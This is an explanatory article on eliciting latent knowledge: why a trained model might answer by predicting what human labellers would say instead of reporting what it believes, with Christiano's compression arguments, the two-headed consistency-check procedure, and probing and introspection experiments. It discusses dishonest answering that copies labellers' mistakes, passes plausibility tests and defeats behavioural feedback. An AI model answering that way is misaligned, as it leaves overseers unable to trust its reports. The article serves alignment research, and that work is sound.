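# Reading Out What a Trained Model Believes: Shared Representations, Consistency Checks and Direct Extraction

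## Why a model's answers may not show what it believes

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a machine-learning model to report what it has learned about the world, including things that the people questioning it cannot check. This is difficult because the training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match those that people wrote for a large set of questions. The model can match them either by working out what is true and reporting it, or by predicting what a person would say. Both methods give the same answers when people are right, but they differ when the model has learned something that people have missed.

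In *Inaccessible Information*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2020) considered a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. The model may represent Alice's thoughts in detail, because thoughts help to explain speech, yet provide no way to find out what she is thinking. Christiano called information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information also happens to supply it. What Alice says tomorrow is accessible because people can check it. What will happen next year may be accessible in the second way, if the simplest model of the next day also works over longer periods. Alice's thoughts are probably not accessible in either way, since a model could predict her words very well without any means of describing her thoughts.

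"Latent" knowledge is hidden from the person asking, and a model can have it without having private sensors. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The operator has the same data as the drone's model but cannot interpret the laser points, so the model may have a much better estimate of the shape and distance of the objects around the drone.

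### The predictor and the questions

Suppose someone has trained a model F (the predictor) to predict an outcome Y from an input X. In Christiano's 2021 example, X is video of the last few days and Y is what happens next, in a world that again includes Alice. F is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent sets the parameters. It measures how wrong the network's output is on some training examples (the loss), calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. The network's activations, written Z, are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to its output.

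Nobody decides in advance what the activations stand for. But F has to represent, in some form, how the world is and how it changes in order to predict well. The part of the network that does this is its world model. The video has people in it, so the world model must have a part that predicts what people do, including how they answer questions. That part is the human model, H.

The aim is to extend F to a function G(X, Q), which takes the same input and a question Q in ordinary language, and returns an answer that draws on everything F has computed. One way to build G is to attach a reader, a component that uses the activations to answer the question. The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier (often a weighted sum of activations) that researchers train to answer one fixed question, such as whether a given sentence is true.

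The developers get training data for G by taking video up to some moment and having human labellers answer questions about what happened next. The labellers can reliably answer typical questions, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" Now suppose F correctly predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, and its forecast of where she goes and whom she meets depends on this. The labellers would see only a woman running errands and would answer that nobody is blackmailing her, but the developers want G to answer that someone is. If it is unclear whether the word "blackmail" fits, they want G to describe the situation well enough for them to judge.

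Saying that F "believes" someone will blackmail Alice is a loose way of saying that its activations carry this information and its predictions depend on it. Friedl and colleagues need an exact definition for their proofs, so they represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, without committing to a philosophical theory of knowledge.

### Two answerers that fit the same data

G could turn out to compute one of at least two functions. The honest answerer, f+, translates the question into the world model's terms, looks up what the predictor believes, and translates the result back into words. The imitating answerer, f−, uses the same world model to predict what the labeller would write in reply, and returns that.

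Evan Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) describes two ways to handle a question using a world model that draws deductions from logical statements. The "honest embedding" translates the question into a logical statement with the same meaning, then translates the conclusion back into language. The "mimicry embedding" leaves the question as a quoted string of characters and searches for deductions about how a human would respond to it, so only the modelled human has to understand the question.

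*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes f+ in more detail, calling it the direct translator and f− the human simulator. Its example is a vault that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The human's graph has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's graph might have no such variable and instead record what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. The direct translator finds the diamond among these points and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator takes only what a human would see, the actions and the video, and runs the human's own inference on them.

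f− therefore cannot distinguish between two situations that look the same to a human. In one pair of cases from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the camera shows a diamond on its pedestal both times, but in the second case the diamond is gone. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers "yes" in both cases, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

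f+ and f− agree on the train question, as they do wherever the labellers and the predictor's belief are both right and the human model correctly predicts what the labellers say. A developer who keeps only questions that the labellers can answer with confidence therefore selects the questions on which the two functions are hardest to tell apart. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the functions behave identically and have the same loss on such a training set, so nothing in the data determines which one gradient descent will find.

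Even f+ needs part of the human model to answer an open question. "What is going on with Alice?" has many honest answers, and choosing among them requires some idea of what the questioner would find relevant. The formal work mostly avoids this problem by using closed questions. In Friedl and colleagues' setup, a question names one variable and an answer gives its value, so an agent with a definite belief has only one honest answer.

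### Honesty and truthfulness

An answer is honest if it reports the model's own best guess and truthful if it is correct. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) use the terms in a compatible way in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, where a model lies when it generates statements it believes to be false, and an honest model is truthful to the best of its own knowledge.

A variation on an example from Friedl and colleagues shows how an honest answer can be untrue. A model receives temperature, rainfall and wind speed from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. The station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and from then on shows "no wind". In the original example, the model learns of the fault, and a capable model then estimates the wind from the other measurements or from what is usual. Suppose instead that the model never learns of the fault.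 It then believes there is no wind and says so even in a gale. To give the true answer, it would have to say something it does not believe.

Comparing a reader's answers with the facts tests the predictor and the reader together, so a wrong answer can come from an honest reader attached to a mistaken predictor. A false "no" counts against the reader only in the Alice case, where F is right about the blackmail.

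The imitating answerer is a function that copies labellers, including their mistakes, and it needs no plan to deceive. By the definition that Wang and colleagues use, it would still be lying about Alice if one counts the predictor's beliefs as its own.

### Why training may favour the imitating answerer

If the data leave the choice open, the outcome depends on which functions the training procedure tends to find. Hubinger's post treats training, as an idealisation, as a search for the function that is most probable given the data and some prior, a prior being a weighting of the candidate functions before any data arrive. The usual choice for this argument is a simplicity prior. The description length L(f) of a function is the number of bits needed to specify it, and a simplicity prior gives the function a weight of 2 to the power −L(f), so that each extra bit halves the weight. The most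 probable function is then the one with the smallest total of

L(f) + Σ −log₂ P_f(recorded answer),

where the sum runs over all the training examples and P_f is the probability that f assigns to the answer the labeller gave. The first term measures how complicated the function is, and the second how badly it fits.

Christiano illustrated the first term with invented numbers. In his example, the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion. The imitating answerer needs perhaps 1,000 more bits and the honest answerer 10,000 more. The difference of 9,000 bits is only nine parts in a billion of the total, but N cancels out of the comparison because both functions include the world model. The prior therefore favours the imitating answerer, f−, by 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. If both functions fit the training set equally well, the data don't change those odds.

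f− is thought to be shorter because a good enough world model already covers the labellers and the process that collects their answers. f− only has to point to the place in that model that represents what ends up in the training set's answer column. f+ has to specify how the words of a natural language correspond to structures in the world model, and much of that correspondence is arbitrary detail that does not compress. H also contains this knowledge, since a model cannot predict how people answer questions without capturing how they use words. Writing out f+ naively therefore duplicates the semantics of the language.

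The figures are illustrative, and gradient descent does not literally minimise description length. The argument depends only on their ordering, which holds only for a capable predictor. The concern therefore grows as models improve, because a weak predictor with a poor model of people would imitate them badly and might fit the labels better by reporting what it knows.

The second reason concerns the other term of the sum. Labellers make mistakes, and an honest answerer that knows better will contradict the recorded answer. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a follow-up that Christiano wrote in 2021, adds that these errors have to be predictable to favour f−. A random slip worsens both functions' fit to the labels by about the same amount, whereas f− reproduces the mistakes that people make systematically. Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful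 AI* gives the example of someone who trains a model to copy a long list of answers, all true except one that the person got wrong. The rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

This effect grows with the amount of data. Suppose that, contrary to the first argument, the prior favoured the honest answerer, f+, by 9,000 bits. Suppose also that 1% of the labels are predictably wrong, and that f− assigns each wrong label a probability close to one, while f+ assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. Each wrong label then reduces f+'s advantage by about 10 bits. After 90,000 labels, 900 of them wrong, the advantage is gone, and more data of the same quality favours f− further. A better prior only delays the point at which f− wins, unless the developers find the mistakes and correct or remove them.

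Careful labelling addresses only the second reason. Friedl and colleagues also prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. Adding tests of whether the answers are plausible has a similar problem, because a model that can predict its labellers' judgements can often also predict which answers will pass a test, and give one of those.

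### Three ways to link the human model and the honest answerer

In posts from 2021, Christiano looked for ways to remove f−'s advantage in description length. He sorted the possible approaches into three kinds in a research note that year, and in December he, Cotra and Xu published the report that named the problem "eliciting latent knowledge". His classification starts from the duplication described above. The predictor already has to learn H, so an honest f+ that could share its content with H would need few additional bits. Christiano worried that a method without such sharing would be unstable, because training would keep pushing the model to remove the duplication in some way the developers did not intend.

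He drew the possibilities as small graphs:

- H ← L → f+ (shared structure)
- H → f? ← f+ (consistency check)
- H → f+ (direct extraction)

The arrows work as they do in a causal graph. Two variables can carry information about each other if they have a common cause, if one causes the other, or if they have a common effect whose value is already known. Such a link is called d-connection. Christiano noted that more general graphs of this type would be possible.

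In the graph for shared structure, L is knowledge that both functions need, such as the meanings of words or what a cat is. The model represents L once and builds both H and f+ from it. Christiano found this the most intuitive approach and thought there was a good chance that models would learn this factorisation without being made to. He mainly doubted whether L exists as a separate piece. A predictor might represent people at a very low level, as firing neurons that together use words correctly, with no simple component to reuse for translation.

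A consistency check, f?, keeps H and f+ as separate functions and tests whether their outputs fit together, for instance whether they give the same answers to questions that the labellers get right. The result of the check is a common effect of H and f+. The two functions are otherwise independent, but once we know that they pass the check, each narrows down what the other can be. Most conceivable human models would misuse the language and fail the check, so a model that specifies f+ first can in principle offset the bits used for f+ by needing fewer for H.

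Direct extraction takes f+ out of H, or assembles it from pieces of H. Christiano considered it nearly a special case of shared structure, though different in feel. He expected that in practice people would supply a richer set of answers and use them to build the translation on top of the finished model. More broadly, the strategy includes probes and other readers that researchers fit to a predictor's activations after training.

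## Sharing one representation between prediction and question answering

In Christiano's strategy of shared structure, H ← L → f+, the human model H and the honest answerer f+ share the knowledge L, so the honest answerer adds to the model only what L does not already contain. Whether sharing L removes the imitating answerer's advantage depends on how much of f+ is in L.

### The compression argument

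Let K stand for description length in bits, since L now means the shared structure, and let W be the world model, which includes H. K(f | L) is the number of bits it takes to specify f for someone who already has L. A simplicity prior compares these totals:

- imitating answerer: K(W) + K(f− | W)
- honest answerer that shares nothing: K(W) + K(f+)
- honest answerer built on L: K(W) + K(f+ | L)

The illustrative figures from the previous section, K(f− | W) = 1,000 and K(f+) = 10,000, come from Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). With these figures, the honest answerer f+ is at least as likely as f− under the prior only if K(f+ | L) is at most 1,000, which means that L must already contain at least 9,000 of f+'s 10,000 bits. Each bit short of 9,000 doubles the odds against f+. If L contains 5,000 of the bits, the prior favours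 f− by 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and if L contains 8,990, it still favours f− by about 1,000 to 1.

The third total leaves out the bits needed to locate L, the shared structure, inside the trillion-bit world model W. With these included, f+ adds K(L | W) + K(f+ | L) bits, and this sum has to fit within the 1,000 bits.

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger asks the same question in terms of W, namely whether we get back the extra bits that f+ uses for natural language once we have the world model. He thinks the answer is "very plausibly yes".

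The imitating answerer specifies a model of the humans and infers the language from it. Christiano wanted to specify the language first and infer much of the human model from it, because he hoped a simple account of language use would generalise better than a model of people.

Even if sharing recovers all the bits, it only removes f−'s advantage under the prior. Because the labels contain predictable mistakes, f− still fits the data better.

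### Two counterexamples

Hubinger gives two cases in which the bits are not recovered. In one, the world model represents people as firing neurons, which is the case that made Christiano doubt whether L exists as a separate piece. Knowledge of what a word means is then spread over the simulated brain's many connections, so K(L | W) is very large, and writing out the meanings of words from scratch may take fewer bits.

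This assumes that K counts only programs that run in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, a short program could work out what each word means by questioning the simulated brain about millions of situations, but it would be too slow to be useful in practice.

The neuron case is a serious possibility for a system that predicts video by simulating physics in fine detail. It seems less likely for a language model, whose inputs and outputs are words and which has little need to represent the brains that produced them. Even for a language model, a convenient L might exist but training might not find it, and nobody has a good way to argue about how hard such a factorisation is to learn.

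In Hubinger's other case, the human model does contain a compact procedure for reasoning in natural language, but the procedure includes people's mistakes, because the model must reproduce them to predict people accurately. L is then easy to find but includes those mistakes. Suppose it takes 300 bits to point to the procedure and another 2,000 to list the corrections that would make it honest. The honest answerer then takes 2,300 bits to specify and the imitating answerer 1,000, while a reader that copies the procedure with its mistakes takes only 300. The copy also fits the training data well, since the labellers make the same mistakes.

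Hubinger concludes that such a reader would behave just like f−. This is right for mistakes in reasoning or in the use of words, but less clear for mistakes caused by missing evidence, as in the blackmail example. If the reader applied the labellers' use of words to everything the predictor has inferred, it might still report the blackmail, but it would fail on questions that people get wrong even when they have all the facts.

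### Sharing the wrong parts

Even if L exists, is easy to find and is free of human error, the model still has to use it in the intended way. The imitating answerer also saves bits by sharing, because it reuses all of H, including the parts that represent what people fail to notice. The training loss does not favour building f+ on L over passing the question to H.

Christiano considered this incentive problem more tractable than the question of whether L exists. One possible solution was a speed penalty, which would penalize running the human model more than translating directly.

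One alternative is to forbid sharing and give the reader no access to the human model's parameters. Christiano thought this unstable because it works against competitiveness, the ability of a safer training method to produce models as capable as those from ordinary training with the same resources. Training would push the model to stop storing the meanings of words twice, and the easiest way may be to discard the honest translation and find some route back to H. Developers would have to resist that pressure throughout training, and it would probably be strongest in the largest models, where removing the duplication would save the most. He therefore kept looking for a method in which removing the duplication leads to f+.

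### A model's own view and the views it attributes to others

A reader built on L needs a predictor that represents how things are separately from what people think. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for this separation in two small language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. They used stories from BigToM, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attribute beliefs to people. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They labeled it by whether Noor believes it and by whether it is true in the story, which they called the oracle's view.

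They then trained linear probes on the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Many heads encoded the oracle's view. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Some heads encoded both the oracle's view and Noor's belief.

To test whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of the most informative heads while the models answered questions about the protagonist's beliefs. They shifted them in the direction that represents "the protagonist believes this and it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories where the protagonist was mistaken, but fell from 95% to 85% on stories where the protagonist was right. The share of story pairs with both versions correct rose from 31% to 58%. Shifting the activations in random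 directions had almost no effect.

The result for DeepSeek is weaker. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, but the share of pairs with both answers correct rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention may have made one kind of answer more likely without helping the model distinguish the two cases.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, interprets these results as a sign that the models represent a distinction between self and other. It also reports evidence that belief representations become more reliable with larger models and with training to follow instructions. However, "self" overstates what the oracle label captures. The label records what the story tells every reader, so the probes separate what a text asserts from what a character thinks, and do not test what the model holds to be true independently of the text.

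In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined how the two views share their content. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then asked for either Anna's belief or the fact. They searched for small parts of the activations that would change the answer when copied from one run into another.

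One part, called the value slot, holds the colour. The slot found using questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 89–95% of its full effect. Another part, called the router, is at the position where the model processes the question and selects whose colour the model reports. Copying the router from another run switched the answer between Anna's belief and the fact without bringing over that run's colour. The result held for Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with about 7 billion parameters. Models of about 3 billion parameters could not reliably work out a character's belief from what the character had seen.

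This is a small working example of H ← L → f+. The model stores the content once and uses it to represent both what a person thinks and what is true. A probe on the value slot alone would return a colour without indicating whether it was a fact or Anna's mistake. The shared representation does not determine which of the two a reader reports, so the incentive problem remains.

Steele and colleagues used a small set of sentence templates, mostly about colours. As in the barista stories, the text supplies the facts. The researchers take no position on whether these internal states count as beliefs.

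In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closer to a model's own view because they test general knowledge. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin, and tracked claims that people accepted at the time but are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They measured the model's view with probes trained to separate true statements from false ones, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

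Further training on 300 in-character answers made Llama identify as the character in 98% of tests, but raised its truth-scale score for the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, and Qwen's by 0.04. When challenged, Llama defended these beliefs 14% of the time. A more intensive method, which trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on the character's descriptions of itself, raised these scores by 0.12 for Llama and 0.09 for Qwen. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. This raised Llama's score for false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28.

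So a language model can play a character at length while its own representation of the facts stays nearly unchanged, although some kinds of training do alter it. The separation is imperfect even in ordinary role-play. When the model was in character, the probe scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Models trained to give false answers in some contexts allow a stricter test.

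A model's own view of the facts can also affect its answer about what someone else believes. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) studies models that are told a user's false belief and asked whether the user holds it, but check whether the belief is true instead. Mistral made a similar error in the barista stories before the intervention, mostly giving the true state of the pitcher as the protagonist's belief. These are failures to imitate people, and they fit the expectation that the imitating answerer becomes a greater danger as models get better at predicting what others think.

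### Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

A model that has already connected its internal representations to words should need little training to describe its own activations, and less than an unrelated model would need. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They took directions in those activations from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing. They fed each direction into an explainer model as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce a description such as "city names".

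The table gives the explainers' scores, out of 100, on features they had not seen and on complete activations. Complete activations are a harder test because the training set contained only single features. A language model judged the feature descriptions. For complete activations, the score measures how well the description predicts where the activation pattern appears.

| Explainer | Unseen features | Complete activations |
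|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target did much better than Qwen3-8B on complete activations, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier related model with similar activations, did just as well as the target. Aligning the larger Llama model's activations with the target's before training also closed much of the gap. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar representations, and using the target itself helps only because it guarantees them.

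That is enough for the compression argument, which depends on how much of the translation from activations to words is already in place. The last row suggests that much of it is. Without any training on the task, Llama described its complete activations better than Qwen did after training, though taking the best of five attempts inflates Llama's score. Llama also learned from less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score from the judge, whereas Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. Data requirements are only a rough guide to description length, but they support the same conclusion.

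Li and colleagues also trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answers would change after an intervention. When the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations, the trained copy of Qwen predicted the outcome exactly in 64% of cases and the trained Llama-3.1-8B in 54%. When they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, the figures were 83% and 58%. The target model stayed fixed while the copy was trained, so strictly speaking the copy explains Qwen as it was before that training.

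Results from other tests conflict on whether models have privileged access, meaning information about their own workings that an outside observer with the same training data lacks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families, even when those models gave the same answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no such advantage. After training on claims about their own and each other's behaviour, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models estimated the randomness setting used to sample their own text no better than the setting used for other models' text.

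The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. In the feature experiments, the explainer receives a piece of the target's activations. If the explainer is a different model from the target, it first has to learn how to interpret that piece. Questions about behaviour are ordinary text, which any capable model can reason about from examples.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show how easily text alone can account for apparent self-knowledge. In one of the experiments they re-examined, models had to predict how strongly they held to a known fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Researchers had calculated the correct labels from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the initial representations of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". For Gemma-3-27B, the classifier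 was right 57% of the time about the strength of the known fact and 50% about that of the contradicting claim, compared with 48% and 42% for the model itself. For Llama-3-70B, the classifier was only slightly ahead.

Singh and colleagues set a further condition for introspection, that a model must represent its own states as states. The honest answerer does not need to meet this condition, because it only has to report that someone is blackmailing Alice, which it can do without representing that the predictor believes it. Their control for information in the input does apply to readers, because a reader that gets its answers from the wording of a question has extracted nothing from the predictor.

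*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the incentive problem, because it examines when a model's reports reuse the computation they describe. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were missing. The training explanations described an earlier version of the model and stayed fixed. A penalty kept the model's other behaviour close to that version, but it still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though it had been trained only on explanations of the old behaviour.

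Guo and colleagues then copied activations between runs with hints and found that changes to the answer and changes to the explanation had a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Training conditions can therefore affect whether a report draws on the process it describes. The researchers think the explanations have to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training, but one of their experiments, which varied the learning rate, suggests this is not the full reason.

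The model here shares the computation behind its answers, which an answerer that imitates the labellers could also describe perfectly. It could correctly say that its reply about Alice would change if the labellers had seen a threatening letter, and still reply that nobody is blackmailing her. In all these experiments, the researchers could also get the right explanation by rerunning the target with a changed input or changed activations, but no such run produces the correct label for what the predictor believes about Alice.

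## Training two question-answering heads to agree

In 2021, Christiano worked out his second strategy, the consistency check H → f? ← f+, as a training procedure. It does not require the predictor to contain a separate shared part L. The model first specifies how language refers to the world, in the honest answerer f+, and training then uses this to narrow down the human model H. If the check saves as many bits on H as f+ requires, the simplicity prior no longer favours the imitating answerer, f−. Christiano presented the procedure as work in progress and thought its details were unlikely to hold up.

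### The two stages

The network has one world model and two heads, which are final parts that each turn the earlier computation into an output. The honest head computes f+ and the imitating head computes f−. They share nearly all their computation because both depend on working out what happens in the world.

The developers collect a trusted dataset of questions that they believe the labellers answered correctly, so f+ and f− should agree on all of them. Christiano then defined a new prior by imagining that someone draws the model at random in two stages:

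1. Draw both heads and part of the world model from the simplicity prior. This part contains no facts about how people answer questions.
2. Draw the rest of the world model, including H. If the heads disagree on the trusted dataset, throw this draw away and repeat until they agree.

Training looks for the model most likely to have produced the labellers' answers under this process. Let θ₁ be the result of the first stage and θ₂ the result of the second. For any pair that passes the check, the probability of ending up with it is

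P(θ₁) × P(θ₂ | θ₁) ÷ P(heads agree | θ₁).

The division comes from the repeated draws. If few human models make the heads agree, each one that does becomes much more probable.

A small example shows how this can help a more complicated model. Suppose the first stage produces an honest candidate with probability 1/64 and an imitating candidate with probability 1/4, and that the correct human model has probability 1/16 after either. In the honest candidate, only the correct human model makes the heads agree, so the second stage always ends with it and the total probability stays at 1/64. In the imitating candidate, both heads imitate, so every human model makes them agree, and the second stage ends with the correct one only 1/16 of the time. The probability of the imitating candidate with the correct human model is therefore 1/4 × 1/16, or 1/64, which removes the honest candidate's initial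 disadvantage of 4 bits.

### The posterior for a neural network

Christiano also gave a version for neural networks, because gradient descent does not draw programs at random. He assumed that training tends to find parameters close to their initial values, θ₀, and modelled this as a penalty on squared distance, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on θ₀. In this version, θ₁ and θ₂ are both complete sets of parameters. The first stage draws θ₁ near θ₀, and the second draws θ₂ near θ₁.

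Let D be the training answers and C(θ) the average disagreement between the two heads on the trusted dataset. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior probability of θ₁ and θ₂ is

log P(D | θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖θ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ)) dθ.

- log P(D | θ₂) measures how well the first head predicts the training answers.
- The two squared distances are the prior. They penalise large changes in either stage.
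- λC(θ₂) penalises disagreement between the heads. λ is a large number, but it has to be finite so that gradient descent has a smooth function to work with.
- The integral adds up the probability of all the networks that the second stage could have produced from θ₁, giving almost no weight to those whose heads disagree. If few networks pass, the integral is small and its logarithm very negative, so subtracting it raises the posterior.

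The last term represents the bits that the check saves. Without this term, the check would only penalize disagreement and would not offset the bits that f+ requires.

### Counting the bits

In Christiano's illustrative figures, the world model takes N bits, the imitating head 1,000 and the honest head 10,000. If the first stage specifies both heads and half the world model, it takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. Without the check, the second stage would take another N/2 bits, for a total of N + 11,000, which is more than either answerer alone would need.

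With the check, the second stage needs to distinguish only among human models that make the heads agree. If the trusted dataset covers enough of the language, these are roughly the human models that use words correctly. Christiano assumed that a randomly drawn human model is as likely to do so as a question-answering function drawn from the simplicity prior, which has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The check then saves 10,000 bits:

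(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This equals the number of bits needed to specify the imitating answerer. The 1,000 bits for the imitating head measure how hard it is to find the labeller's answer in the world model. They don't affect how likely a random human model is to use language correctly, so they shouldn't be subtracted from the saving. One reader of the proposal did subtract them, and got 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads.

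The saving shrinks if random world models produce competent speakers more often than the simplicity prior produces competent answerers. Christiano gave the deliberately silly example of a world model that simulates physics from the big bang until language users evolve and take over. Such a model might strongly favour correct language, so the check would rule out less. He thought he could handle these cases by combining the procedure with iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to answer questions too hard for them alone, but he did not work this out.

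An ordinary simplicity prior could in principle find the same compression. A short program could store the heads and the agreement condition, and search for a human model that satisfies it. However, the program would have to repeat this enormous search for every question. Christiano's procedure moves the search into training, so the finished network can answer at normal speed.

### Why the check only removes a disadvantage

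The check can save at most about as many bits as it takes to specify the honest head. A second-stage draw can always make the heads agree by making one a copy of the other. Even if the developers prevented changes to the heads, the draw could contain a copy of f+ in the part of the world model that produces people's answers. Specifying that copy takes roughly 10,000 bits, so the chance of agreement never falls far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

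At best, then, the two-headed model ties with the imitating answerer. Even if training finds a model with one head of each kind, the heads agree on the whole trusted dataset, so the developers do not know which one to use.

### A second dataset to favour the honest head

Christiano's next step was to use two labelling processes. In the simple process, a person answers questions about what is happening around them. In the complex process, people collect camera footage, answers from many witnesses and other records, get help from machine-learning systems, and try their best to answer correctly. They can also label imagined situations that a generative model produces, including ones where the simple process would fail.

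The small dataset contains questions that the simple process answers correctly. The developers use it for the agreement check. The large dataset contains the same questions plus perhaps a tenth as many where the complex process has caught a mistake by the simple process. The first head has to predict the answers in the large dataset.

If ordinary training includes correctly labelled cases of blackmail, the model can still learn to imitate the more careful labellers, and nobody can add correctly labelled cases where those labellers are wrong. In the two-headed model, a head that imitates this more complex labelling process also has to compete with a pair of heads whose complexity, measured in bits, is mostly offset by the consistency check.

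Suppose the head that imitates the simple process takes 1,000 bits to specify, the head that imitates the complex process takes 2,000, and the honest head takes 10,000. Each of the two positions can hold any of the three heads, which gives nine pairs. Developers would use the head in the first position to answer questions.

| First head | Second head | Bits for heads | Bits saved | Total | Assumption |
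|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Honest | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 | The small dataset is rich enough to determine correct language use |
| Honest | Complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 | Imitating the complex process takes 1,000 more bits than imitating the simple one |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 | Two copies of one head cost no more than one |
| Complex | Simple | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | above N + 1,000 | The two processes would often agree even in a random world model |
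| Complex | Complex | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 | Two copies of one head cost no more than one |
| Complex | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 | The complex head stays harder to specify than the simple one even when the honest head is known |
| Simple | Any of the three | – | – | Poor fit | The large dataset contains enough mistakes by the simple process |

The honest head paired with the simple imitator has the lowest total among the pairs that fit the data. Christiano called the assumptions behind this result "somewhat-heroic", and models outside the table might have an even lower total.

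Its lead of 1,000 bits over the pair of complex imitators equals the extra bits needed to imitate the complex process. If that process took only 10 more bits to imitate, the lead would shrink to 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Christiano thought the gap would be largest when the complex process uses AI assistants, because a model cannot easily simulate another model as large as itself. The model might instead have to work out how several such models would behave together. His main concern was that imitating the simple process efficiently might require equally complicated shortcuts.

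A commenter on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger's analysis of the procedure, questioned whether the small dataset could be both reliable and rich enough. Developers can be confident about how many chairs are in a room, but less so about the best advice for designing it. A dataset of factual questions may teach the model to put single statements into words, but not to choose among many true statements when answering an open question. The check might then recover only part of the 10,000 bits.

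### Labels that the model can recognise as wrong

Wrong labels can also cancel the honest answerer's lead. With the figures from the first section, each predictable mistake reduces the honest answerer's fit by about 10 bits, so 100 such mistakes by the complex process would cancel a lead of 1,000 bits. Christiano therefore wanted labels that are not wrong in any way the model can identify.

In his example, a person counting the chairs in a room misses one that is hidden from view, and so do people who later study the video. The resulting wrong label does no harm if the model has no information about the hidden chair, because f+ would then give the same answer. The label favours imitation only if the model has information about both the chair and why people overlooked it.

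Christiano suggested comparing pairs of answers from the model and recording a preference only when people are confident that one answer is better. An honest answer is then penalised only if people are confident that the other answer is better. The model could also argue that they are mistaken, and its argument would only have to be plausible enough for them to withhold judgement. A dishonest model could invent such arguments, but the comparisons would give it no advantage. Christiano had ideas for this step but no complete method.

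### Attacks on the original check

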